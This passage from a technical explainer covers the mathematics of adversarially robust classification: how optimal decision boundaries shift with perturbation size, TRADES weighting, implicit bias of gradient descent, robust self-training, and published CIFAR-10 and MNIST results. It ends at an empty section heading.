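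Rob(b) = (mass of ρ0 to the right of b − ε) + (mass of ρ1 to the left of b + ε)

Moving b slightly to the right protects more class 0 inputs, at the rate ρ0(b − ε), and exposes more class 1 inputs, at the rate ρ1(b + ε). At the best position the two rates are equal:

ρ0(b − ε) = ρ1(b + ε)

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive this condition for classifiers with any finite number of boundary points. At ε = 0, it reduces to the Bayes condition, ρ0(b) = ρ1(b). For ε > 0, it depends on the densities at two points 2ε apart, not on the densities at the boundary.

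In one example, both classes are Gaussian with unit variance. Class 0 is centred at −1 and has 80% of the data, and class 1 is centred at +1 and has 20%. Taking logarithms of the condition gives 2b(1 − ε) = ln 4, so the ideal boundary is at b = ln 2/(1 − ε).

| ε | Best boundary | Clean error there | Robust error there | Robust error if the boundary stays at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
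| 0.25 | 0.92 | 11.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 19.2% | 20.0% | 27.2% |

At ε = 0.5 the boundary has moved by 0.69, which is more than ε, and lies beyond the centre of the smaller class. The move changes the predictions for about 8% of inputs, correcting about 3% and making about 5% wrong. The classifier then gets 65% of the smaller class wrong. As ε approaches 1, the boundary goes to infinity and the classifier predicts class 0 everywhere. If the classes are equally common, ln 4 becomes ln 1 = 0, and the boundary stays at 0 for every ε below 1.

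No classifier of any shape has a lower robust error in this example than the one with a single boundary at ln 2/(1 − ε). One permitted attack shifts every class 0 input right by ε and every class 1 input left by ε, which produces two Gaussians centred at −1 + ε and 1 − ε. A classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on these shifted data, whose Bayes boundary is also ln 2/(1 − ε).

### The boundary error as a perimeter

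With more than one dimension, the boundary has a shape as well as a position. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, show what the objective charges for that shape. Let A be the region that the classifier labels class 1. Then

Rob(A) = Nat(A) + ε · Per(A)

where ε · Per(A) is the mass of class 0 outside A but within ε of it, plus the mass of class 1 inside A but within ε of its edge. This is the boundary error from the earlier decomposition. Dividing it by ε turns it into a kind of length. When ε is small, the strip along the boundary has a mass of about ε times the boundary's length, with each piece of the length weighted by the density of the data there. A boundary is therefore expensive if it is long or runs through dense data. Where there are no data within ε, it costs nothing, however crooked it is.

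Bungert and colleagues use this form to prove that, for the Euclidean distance and any ε above zero, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. The result holds even if the Bayes boundary is jagged, and it applies to both finite datasets and continuous distributions.

The perimeter can also determine which boundary is optimal when several have the same clean error. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under a smoothness condition, the optimal robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter as ε shrinks to zero. In one example, every boundary position from −1 to 1 gives the same clean error. An imbalance between the classes then puts the boundary at −1, which assigns the whole interval to class 1. So even a vanishingly small ε can move a boundary a long way if the clean error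 is the same at every position in between.

### How the boundary moves as ε grows

García Trillos and Murray treat ε as if it were time and ask how fast the boundary moves. Differentiating the one-dimensional condition gives

db/dε = [ρ0′(b − ε) + ρ1′(b + ε)] / [ρ0′(b − ε) − ρ1′(b + ε)]

At ε = 0, the numerator is the slope of the total density ρ = ρ0 + ρ1. The denominator is negative because the more likely class changes from 0 to 1 at b. The boundary therefore starts to move towards sparser data as ε increases. In the Gaussian example, it initially moves 0.69 units per unit of ε, then speeds up, and its total movement exceeds ε once ε passes about 0.31.

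The boundary can move even when the two classes are equally common. García Trillos and Murray give an example with equally common classes in which class 1 is centred at 0 with standard deviation 1 and class 0 is centred at 2 with standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between about −2.57 and 1.24. As ε grows, both ends of this interval move outwards into sparser data, so the region predicted as class 1, the narrower class, expands. By their formula, the left end initially moves 2.6 units per unit of ε and the right end 0.73.

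In higher dimensions the curvature of the boundary also matters. Let v be the speed at which the boundary moves outwards from the class 1 region, let ∂ denote a slope in that direction, and let K be the sum of the boundary's curvatures, which is positive for a ball. At ε = 0,

v = −(∂ρ + ρK) / (∂ρ0 − ∂ρ1)

The paper prints the two terms of the denominator in the opposite order, but its one-dimensional formula and its derivation from the perimeter both give the order used here. The ∂ρ term again moves the boundary towards sparser data. The ρK term shortens the boundary by pulling in bulges, even where the density is constant.

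One of their examples isolates the curvature term. The data are uniform over a ball of radius 1, and the probability of class 0 equals the distance from the centre, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 within radius 0.5. In the plane, solving their condition gives a best radius of

r = [1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)] / 4

The disc shrinks to a radius of 0.35 at ε ≈ 0.089, where its robust error is one third, the same as for a classifier that predicts class 0 everywhere. For larger ε, every disc has a higher robust error than that classifier, so the optimal boundary disappears and the clean error jumps from about 27% to 33%. García Trillos and Murray's equation describes a boundary that moves smoothly, so it cannot track this disappearance. In one dimension, under mild conditions, they prove that the equation's solution is the global optimum for small enough ε. In higher dimensions, the proof also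 assumes that a smooth solution exists.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* proves that, when ε is small, the optimal robust boundary stays within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. A corner allows more movement because cutting it off to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces boundary error by about εr. Clean error increases by only about r³, since the cut region has an area of about r² and the two class densities are nearly equal there. The reduction and the increase balance when r is about √ε.

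These bounds assume that data occur everywhere and that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. In the smooth case, the proof gives a constant proportional to the number of dimensions, d, and in the ball example the boundary does initially move d − 1 units per unit of ε. With thousands of dimensions, a movement of "order ε" can therefore be many times ε.

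### More than one ideal boundary

The optimal robust classifier need not be unique. If two classifiers are optimal, then so are the classifier that predicts class 1 wherever either of them does and the classifier that predicts class 1 only where both do, according to *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024). In that paper, Frank defines uniqueness "up to degeneracy". Roughly, two optimal classifiers count as the same if every way of relabeling the inputs on which they disagree gives an optimal classifier.

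*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) restates the result that, for two equally common Gaussians with the same variance, the optimum is unique in this sense exactly when ε is less than half the distance between their centres. With centres at −1 and +1, uniqueness fails once ε reaches 1. The shifting attack can then make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%. Always predicting class 0 and always predicting class 1 both have a robust error of 50%, so both are optimal even though they disagree on every input. If the classes instead make up 80% and 20% of the data, this tie disappears, because always predicting the larger class has a robust error of 20%, compared with 80% for always predicting the smaller one.

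Frank also gives a distribution that has a unique Bayes classifier but more than one optimal robust classifier for every ε above zero, however small.

In one dimension, if the data have a density, every optimal robust classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart. If two boundary points are less than 2ε apart, every input between them is within ε of one of them, so an attacker can always push it across. Minimizing robust error therefore removes fine detail from the boundary wherever there are data.

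*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* connects the uniqueness of the optimal classifier with consistency, the property that driving a surrogate training loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. In Frank's earlier counterexample to consistency, both classes are uniform over the same ball, and the optimal classifier is not unique because both constant classifiers are optimal.

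### Where the data leave the boundary free

Robust error depends only on how the classifier labels inputs within ε of the data support, so when the gap between two classes is wider than 2ε, the boundary can move within part of that gap without changing the robust error.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates this with four points in the plane. On the left, a class 0 point at height 0.9 lies below a class 1 point at height 1.1. On the right, the class 0 point is also at height 0.9, but the class 1 point is at height 2. With ε = 0.1, the boundary must pass through height 1.0 on the left, where the two ε-balls touch. On the right, it can pass at any height from 1.0 to 1.9. A person would probably choose the middle of that gap, but robust error is the same anywhere in it. The distances between classes measured on image datasets exceed 2ε, which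 suggests that most photographs are like the right-hand pair.

In such gaps, only perturbed inputs that the distribution never produces constrain the boundary. Bungert and colleagues illustrate this with one point of class 0 at −1 and one of class 1 at +1. If an attacker may move inputs only to other possible inputs, every boundary between the points has zero robust error for any ε below 2. If the attacker may move them anywhere within ε, the boundary must stay at least ε from each point for zero robust error, which is possible only up to ε = 1.

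Chowdhury and Urner also bound how much the robust optimum can differ from the Bayes classifier. Let m be the share of inputs within ε of the Bayes boundary, which they place midway through any gap. The Bayes classifier's robust error is at most its clean error plus m, and the robust optimum's robust error is no higher than the Bayes classifier's. Since a classifier's clean error cannot exceed its robust error, the robust optimum's clean error is within m of the lowest possible. If the label is a fixed function of the input, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share m of inputs.

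This guarantee can fail abruptly. In the two-point example, just below ε = 1, m is zero and the midway boundary is perfect. Just above it, no classifier can be both correct and robust at both points, and a constant classifier that gets half the data wrong is among the optimal ones. With random labels, Chowdhury and Urner show that the two optima can disagree on half the inputs even when m is small, although their errors are still close.

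### When the balls cover everything

The striped interval of Zhang and colleagues, which alternates between negative and positive stripes of width ε, is the opposite extreme because it has data everywhere. No classifier has a robust error below 50% on it. Each input x in a negative stripe can be paired with x + ε in the next, positive stripe. Their midpoint is within ε of both, but a classifier can give it only one label, so an attacker can cause an error on at least one input in every pair.

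The "positive everywhere" classifier is one of several that reach this limit. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are ten stripes, the first of which is negative. "Negative everywhere" also reaches 50%, as does a single boundary at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with negative labels on its left. With the boundary at 0.2, the negative stripe from 0 to 0.1 and the four positive stripes from 0.3 onwards are safe, which makes five stripes out of ten. The Bayes classifier switches its label nine times on this interval, whereas the optimal classifiers listed here switch at most once. Full coverage therefore forces a large change from the Bayes boundary but does not determine a unique new one.

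The TRADES penalty does distinguish between these classifiers, because it also responds to label changes around misclassified inputs. With a boundary at 0.2, the inputs between 0.1 and 0.3, which make up 20% of the data, are all misclassified and have a label change in their balls. The two constant classifiers have no label changes, so a penalty that counts such changes is lower for them.

### Weighting the boundary error by β

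The results so far concern plain robust error, in which natural error and boundary error count equally. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting one of them more heavily, which corresponds to minimising

Nat + β · Bdy = Nat + βε · Per

For small ε, the weight β has nearly the same effect as multiplying ε by β, so the boundary starts to move β times as fast. The exact one-dimensional condition becomes

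(1 − β)·ρ0(b) + β·ρ0(b − ε) = (1 − β)·ρ1(b) + β·ρ1(b + ε)

Setting β = 1 gives back the earlier condition, and β = 0 gives the Bayes boundary.

In the Gaussian example with shares of 80% and 20% and ε = 0.1, minimizing plain robust error moves the boundary from 0.69 to 0.77. With β = 6, the usual TRADES weight, the boundary moves from 0.69 to about 1.24, a shift of more than five times ε, and clean error rises from 11.2% to 12.9%. At ε = 0.5 with β = 6, always predicting class 0 is better than any boundary position. Even with equal shares, where minimizing plain robust error leaves the boundary at 0, a constant classifier becomes better at ε = 0.5 once β exceeds about 2.3.

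The weight β can also determine which of two classifiers with equal robust error is preferred. In the earlier example with equally common points at −1 and +1, let ε be between 1 and 2. A classifier that predicts class 1 at exactly +1 and class 0 everywhere else has no natural error and a boundary error of 50%. A constant classifier that always predicts class 0 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Both have a robust error of 50%, but the constant classifier is better under the weighted objective when β is above 1 and worse when β is below 1.

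If we also count label changes at misclassified inputs, as the TRADES penalty does, the penalty for a boundary through overlapping classes roughly doubles. In the 80–20 example, β = 6 then removes the boundary even at ε = 0.1. But these calculations count errors, whereas the KL penalty is very small for a label change between two unconfident predictions. A real TRADES network can therefore keep a boundary that the weighted error count would remove.

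If a classifier has no natural error and no boundary error, it is optimal for every β. Increasing β therefore gives no reason to prefer one such classifier over another, even if their boundaries lie at different positions in the gap between the classes.

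## How shared parameters carry a local change to distant inputs

A trained model has a limited set of parameters, and most of them affect its output at many inputs at once. It therefore may not be able to change its boundary only near the data, as an ideal classifier could.

### The reach of one gradient step

Let f(x) be the score of a model with parameters θ, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to θ. Suppose one step of gradient descent, with step size η, reduces the loss at a perturbed input x′. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, the step changes θ by −η·g·∇f(x′). To first order, the score at any other input z then changes by

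−η · g · (∇f(z) · ∇f(x′))

This formula does not include the distance between z and x′. The change at z is large if the scores at z and x′ depend on the parameters in similar ways, and zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular.

For a linear score f(x) = w·x, the product of the gradients is z·x′. It grows as z moves outwards along the direction of x′, so the largest changes can occur far from the data. For a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units, output weights fixed at ±1/√m and only the first layer trained, the product is z·x′ multiplied by the share of hidden units that are active (have a positive input) at both z and x′. Such a network can limit a change to one area only if most of the units active there are inactive at distant inputs.

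Over many training steps, the changes caused by different training points can cancel out at distant inputs, but no term in the loss rewards this.

### The dual norm in a linear classifier

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, we can work out the worst perturbation exactly. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst δ moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which costs ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a general norm, the cost is ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual. So for a training point x with label y,

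lowest y·f(x′) in the ball = y·f(x) − ε‖w‖\*

The subtracted term is the same for every training point. Training can reduce it relative to the score only by rotating w, which tilts the whole boundary because the boundary is a single hyperplane.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the two-class TRADES penalty becomes φ(|f(x)|·(|f(x)| − ε‖w‖\*)/λ). The distance from x to the hyperplane is |f(x)|/‖w‖\*, so |f(x)| − ε‖w‖\* is positive exactly when x is more than ε from the boundary. The penalty depends on the training point x only through its score f(x), but it also depends on the weights, which set the score at every input.

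*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang et al., 2019) gives an extreme example of local robustness training acting through shared weights. When ε is larger than the biggest margin any linear classifier can achieve, adversarial training with the exponential loss has the same solution as standard training with an added penalty on the dual norm of the weights, a problem that contains no ε-balls.

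### A distant label that has to change

With one positive training point at (1, 0.5) and one negative point at (−1, −0.5), the linear classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin has w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. Its score at the distant input (−3, 10) is −3 + 5 = 2, so it labels that input positive.

The ℓ∞ distance from this line to each training point is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83, so the line is not robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.9. A linear classifier that is robust to them must satisfy both

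w₁ + 0.5w₂ + b > 0.9(|w₁| + |w₂|)

w₁ + 0.5w₂ − b > 0.9(|w₁| + |w₂|)

Adding the two inequalities removes b and gives w₁ + 0.5w₂ > 0.9(|w₁| + |w₂|). So w₁ must be positive, because 0.5w₂ can never exceed 0.9|w₂|. Rescaling all the weights doesn't change the labels, so we can set w₁ = 1.

If w₂ is zero or positive, the combined condition gives w₂ < 0.25, and the first and second conditions together give |b| < 0.1 − 0.4w₂. The score at (−3, 10) is −3 + 10w₂ + b, which is then less than −2.9 + 9.6w₂, and so less than −0.5. If w₂ is negative, b is still below 0.1, so the score is below −2.9. Every robust linear classifier therefore labels (−3, 10) negative.

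That input is at ℓ∞ distance 9.5 from the positive training point and 10.5 from the negative one, both more than ten times ε. The same conclusion holds for every ε from about 0.885 up to 1, where linear classifiers can no longer be robust at both training points.

### Which robust boundary training prefers

For smaller ε, some robust classifiers keep the old label at (−3, 10) and others change it, so the label there depends on which classifier training produces. When a line can separate the classes, standard training by gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. Li and colleagues cite this result from earlier work by Soudry and others.

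Li and colleagues prove a matching result for adversarial training. The weights approach the direction that maximises, over w of ℓ2 length 1,

(smallest y·w·x over the training points) − ε‖w‖\*

This line has the largest ℓ2 margin between the ε-balls, whereas standard training finds the line with the largest margin between the points. In the example, the ℓ∞ balls are squares. Up to ε = 0.5, their nearest corners determine the boundary, and the weights are proportional to (1 − ε, 0.5 − ε). From ε = 0.5 onwards, the squares' vertical ranges overlap and the boundary is vertical.

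| ε in adversarial training | w₂/w₁ | Score at (−3, 10) with w₁ = 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0.50 | 2.00 | positive |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | positive |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.14 | negative |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | −1.33 | negative |
| 0.5 to just below 1 | 0 | −3.00 | negative |

The distant label changes once ε passes about 0.29, although the standard boundary is robust up to 0.83. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) uses the same fact in general form: the standard classifier has a positive margin under attack as long as ε is below its distance to the data. Between 0.29 and 0.83, adversarial training could therefore keep the standard boundary and still classify everything in both balls correctly, but it moves the boundary because it is biased toward a different solution.

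Whether adversarial training changes the boundary that training approaches depends on the norm. With ℓ2 balls, the subtracted term is ε for every w of length 1, so it doesn't affect which direction is optimal, and Li and colleagues prove that ℓ2 adversarial training approaches the same boundary as standard training. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) states the underlying equivalence that, on separable data, finding the most robust linear classifier for a given norm is the same problem as finding the one with the largest margin in that norm. Standard gradient descent already solves this problem for ℓ2, but its error in direction shrinks like 1/log T after T steps, compared with roughly 1/√T for ℓ2 adversarial training with a well-chosen ε. A standard run and an adversarial run of finite length can therefore still end with different boundaries.

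Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ result requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, which would be too small to be useful in practice. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) largely addresses this problem for logistic regression by proving faster convergence to the same direction under weaker conditions.

These theorems concern adversarial training against the true label, which favours the largest perturbed margin. A rough calculation suggests that the KL form of TRADES does the same, but that the original two-class form with a logistic loss favours the largest clean margin. Let s be the length of the weight vector, and let m and m′ be the smallest clean and perturbed margins for weights of length 1. For confident and robust predictions, the clean loss is about e^(−s·m) and the KL penalty about e^(−s·m′). Since m′ is smaller than m, the penalty dominates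 as s grows, and training favours a large m′. The two-class penalty shrinks like e^(−s²·m·m′/λ), much faster than the clean loss, so the clean loss dominates once the classifier is robust, and training favours a large m. At ε = 0.5 in the example, the KL form would therefore make the boundary vertical, while the two-class form would leave it on the standard line.

### Correct labels nearby, larger errors elsewhere

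*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies models with more parameters than training points, which can fit the training data in many ways. Its setting is regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference from the true value. The true function is linear, y = x·θ\*, and the data have no noise.

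The learner uses minimum-norm interpolation, which picks the parameter vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero produces the same solution. The standard estimator fits only the original data, while the augmented estimator also fits extra correctly labeled points, such as perturbed copies of the training inputs. Since the true function fits the extra points too, one would expect them only to help.

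Their smallest example has three parameters. The training set contains the single input (0, 0, 1), so the standard estimator learns θ₃ correctly and sets the other two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label fixes the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which the minimum-norm rule splits equally. If the true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the augmented estimator sets both to 0.5. The prediction at (0, 1, 0) then moves from the correct value, 0, to 0.5.

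Whether the average error rises depends on which inputs are common. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights on the first two directions in Σ, the covariance matrix of the natural inputs. The error is λ₁ for the standard estimator and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 for the augmented one, so adding the correctly labelled point raises the error when λ₂ > 3λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

The general condition has the same structure. The original data leave part of θ\* undetermined. Let v be the portion of that part which the extra points reveal, and w the portion that remains hidden. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

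error of standard estimator − error of augmented estimator = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the gain from learning v, and it is never negative. The second term can be negative, because the error in w may have partly cancelled the error in v before the learner corrected v. Augmentation raises the clean error exactly when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

Augmentation cannot raise the error if Σ is the identity matrix, because v and w are perpendicular and the norm that the learner minimises then weights errors in the same way as the natural inputs. It also cannot raise the error if the combined data determine every parameter, or if it adds a single point that lies along an eigenvector of Σ. If the new part of a single extra point mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, adding the point raises the error for at least one true function.

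TRADES compares outputs and does not supply labels for perturbed inputs, but the theorem still covers a strict version of its penalty that requires equal outputs at x and x′. This requirement is the same as adding the input x′ − x with target 0, a step that Raghunathan and colleagues also use.

The effect also occurs in another of their examples, where the learner minimises the ℓ1 norm instead of the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm favours solutions with few nonzero weights. The target is 2.5 for every input. Trained on (1.5, 1, 0) alone, the learner puts all its weight on the first coordinate and correctly predicts 2.5 for (1.5, 0, 1). Adding (0, 1, 1.5), a permitted perturbation of the training input, makes the learner put all its weight on the second coordinate instead. Its prediction for (1.5, 0, 1), which is not a permitted perturbation, then falls from 2.5 to 0.

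### The spline staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues' main example is fitting a curve to a staircase function, which rounds each input down to a whole number. Nearly all natural inputs are whole numbers, which lie at the left edges of the stairs, and a permitted perturbation moves an input a little further along the same stair. The learner fits the cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that has the least total curvature.

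The standard estimator trained on the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is a straight line. It is exactly right at every whole number, including those beyond the training data, and wrong only at the perturbed inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues then add one correctly labelled perturbed point at a time. Adding 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 raises the error sharply because it changes the curve's direction beyond the training data.

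We can calculate the effect of adding the point 4.5, whose correct value is 4. The spline has to level off between 4 and 4.5, and beyond 4.5 it continues as a straight line with a slope of about −0.18. At 9, it predicts about 3.2, while the standard estimator correctly predicts 9. If we turn both curves into classifiers that label an input positive when the prediction is at least 6, the standard curve's decision boundary is at 6. The augmented curve never reaches 6 on this staircase, which ends at 9.5, so adding one correct label at 4.5 removes the boundary from that range.

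Augmentation can increase error by an arbitrarily large factor. Raghunathan and colleagues construct staircases with s steps on which the augmented estimator's error exceeds the standard estimator's by a factor that grows at least as fast as s², while the standard estimator's error goes to zero.

In the staircase example, extra points near the training data increase the error on natural inputs because they combine local and global directions. Raghunathan and colleagues find that the eigenvectors of Σ for the staircase are waves. Slow waves describe the curve's global shape and have large eigenvalues, so errors in them add heavily to the error on natural inputs. Fast waves describe local detail and have small eigenvalues. With training points at 0 and 1, the straight line misses mostly local detail, namely the flat part of each stair. An extra point at 1.5 has both local and global components,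 so fitting it recovers some of the missing detail but introduces an error in the global shape. Points farther away are almost entirely global and nearly perpendicular to what the line misses, so fitting them changes little.

The staircase example also shows which problems are at risk. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that error can increase a lot only if the true function is more complex than the standard estimator, as measured by the learner's norm. If the true function were a straight line, adding correctly labelled points near the training data could not bend the fitted curve away from it.

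### Robust self-training

If the trouble comes from a poor choice among robust solutions, a better rule for choosing should help, and robust self-training supplies one. First, standard training on the labelled data produces a model that labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. Robust training on both sets then produces a second model. Three papers from 2019, one co-written by Raghunathan, proposed this method to increase robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues later explained why it also protects clean accuracy.

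For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the clean error of robust self-training never exceeds that of the standard estimator, and that its robust error equals its clean error. Among the solutions that fit the labelled data and stay constant under every permitted perturbation, the method picks the one whose predictions on natural inputs are closest to the standard estimator's. These solutions form a flat set that contains the true function. Moving from any starting point to the closest point of a flat set never increases the distance to another point in the set, so the chosen solution is at least as close to the true function as the standard estimator is.

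Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The methods in the last four rows of the table used the same 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | 83.2% | 56.5% |
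| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 5.7 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 7.7. Robust consistency training also uses the unlabelled images, but it only trains the model to give constant outputs around them, without using the standard model's labels. It covers many more ε-balls than TRADES does on the labelled images alone, yet its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Covering more ε-balls is therefore not enough to explain the recovery in clean accuracy, and agreement with the standard model appears to be important.

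Robust self-training only partly recovers the lost clean accuracy at this ε. With TRADES, it is still 5.5 points below standard training and 6.7 points below standard self-training, which used the same images. The loss disappears with smaller perturbations. At ε = 2/255, in a smaller network, clean accuracy was 94.63% with standard training, 92.69% with adversarial training and 95.15% with robust self-training. For rotations and shifts of the image, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, and robust self-training raised it from 95.0% to 95.8%.

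Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images, as expected if the loss of accuracy comes from having too little data to determine the right solution. But many other explanations predict the same trend, so this is weaker evidence for their account than the comparison with robust consistency training.

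### Directions that clean data never reach

Perturbed inputs also affect weights that clean inputs leave alone. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the two-layer ReLU network described above when all the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Let hidden unit i have weight vector wᵢ and output weight uᵢ. For a training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

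g · uᵢ · 1[wᵢ·x > 0] · x

where g is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Every update is a multiple of x. If x lies in the subspace, so does the update, and the component of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training.

These leftover random weights make the network sensitive to changes that no natural input contains. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slope of the score out of the subspace is at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where k of the m units are active, the input has d dimensions and ℓ of them lie outside the subspace. If half the units are active and ℓ is 90% of d, the slope is at least 0.47. They also show that, in a narrow enough network with enough active units of the right sign, moving any input in the subspace along one fixed direction out of it, by a distance that depends on the input, can flip the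 input's label.

In adversarial training, the loss acts at x + δ, and the updates are multiples of x + δ. If δ has a component outside the subspace, the perpendicular weights now change. The same gradient formula tells us in which direction. Let G be the part of the slope at x that points out of the subspace, and let S be the length of the full slope. The worst small ℓ2 perturbation goes against the slope, so its outside component is −yεG/S. If the same units stay active, one update multiplies G by

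1 − η|g|εk/(mS)

Because the label y cancels, positive and negative training points both shrink G, and their effects add up. The TRADES penalty has the same effect to first order, because it pulls the output at x + δ towards the output at x. The clean-accuracy term in TRADES contributes nothing outside the subspace.

Other inputs use the same weights. Let x₀ be any input in the subspace at which roughly the same units are active, however far it is from the training points. If no unit switches on or off between x₀ and the boundary, the nearest boundary point in a direction perpendicular to the subspace is about |N(x₀)|/‖G‖ from x₀, where N is the network's score. Halving G doubles this distance, so the boundary near x₀ moves even when x₀ is far from every training ball.

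Ordinary weight decay also shrinks the leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues show that T steps with step size η and decay strength λ multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 78,200 steps, or 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the factor is about 0.02. Starting from smaller random weights has a similar effect. In their experiments with a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, scaling down the initial first-layer weights more moved the boundary farther away outside the subspace but barely moved it within the subspace. How much TRADES adds in these directions therefore depends on the weight decay and initialization of the standard run we compare it with.

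### What holds in deep networks

The gradient-step formula holds for any differentiable model, including a deep network, as long as the step is small. The reason why clean data leave some first-layer weights unchanged also applies to deep networks. In a fully connected network, the chain rule makes the gradient for each first-layer unit a multiple of the input, however many layers follow. In a convolutional network, the same reasoning applies to the small image patches that the first-layer filters process. This reasoning assumes plain gradient descent, though. Weight decay changes the weights that clean data would otherwise leave alone, and an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately can move an update out of the subspace.

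Real images lie only roughly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, and 153 do so in MNIST, which has 784. The remaining variance gives standard training some signal in the other directions, so the weights in those directions do not stay exactly at their initial values. The theorem about label-flipping perturbations is further from practice because it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows no more than eight hidden units at CIFAR-10's input size. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data sets as an open problem.

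The dual-norm formula applies to a deep network only locally, because the network's slope differs from input to input. A penalty that flattens the network at the training images therefore need not flatten it elsewhere, and the proof that a distant label must change does not apply. Li and colleagues point out that very wide networks evolve much like linear models during gradient descent, and suggest studying whether their results extend to such networks.

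The least certain part of this explanation is which solution the training algorithm reaches. For linear models, we know which solution gradient descent approaches, and in the examples its bias toward that solution moves the boundary even when the loss does not require it. For deep networks, we have no comparable formula for the boundary. Minimum-norm interpolation is at best an analogy for image classifiers. It explains why robust self-training should help, and the CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, but the size and direction of any boundary shift in a particular deep network have to be measured.

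## What happens at unseen images and unseen perturbations

Comparing clean accuracy on test images is the easiest way to look for a change outside the training set. If a classifier trained with TRADES labels a test image differently from one trained with standard training, the boundary has moved across that image.

### Accuracy as the penalty grows

Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten values of β, from 0.1 to 5, and measured clean and robust accuracy on test images. They used a ResNet-18 with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network with ε = 0.1 for MNIST.

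| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as β rises. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0.

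All the CIFAR-10 networks had the same training images and the same ε, so the covered region is the same for each. But clean accuracy differs by 9.59 points between β = 0.1 and β = 5, so these two networks label at least 9.59% of the test images differently. The boundary at unseen images therefore depends both on how heavily the loss weights the penalty and on where the loss evaluates it.

On MNIST, the same increase in β lowers accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points, or 25 of the 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the task is easier.

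### A lower bound on changed labels

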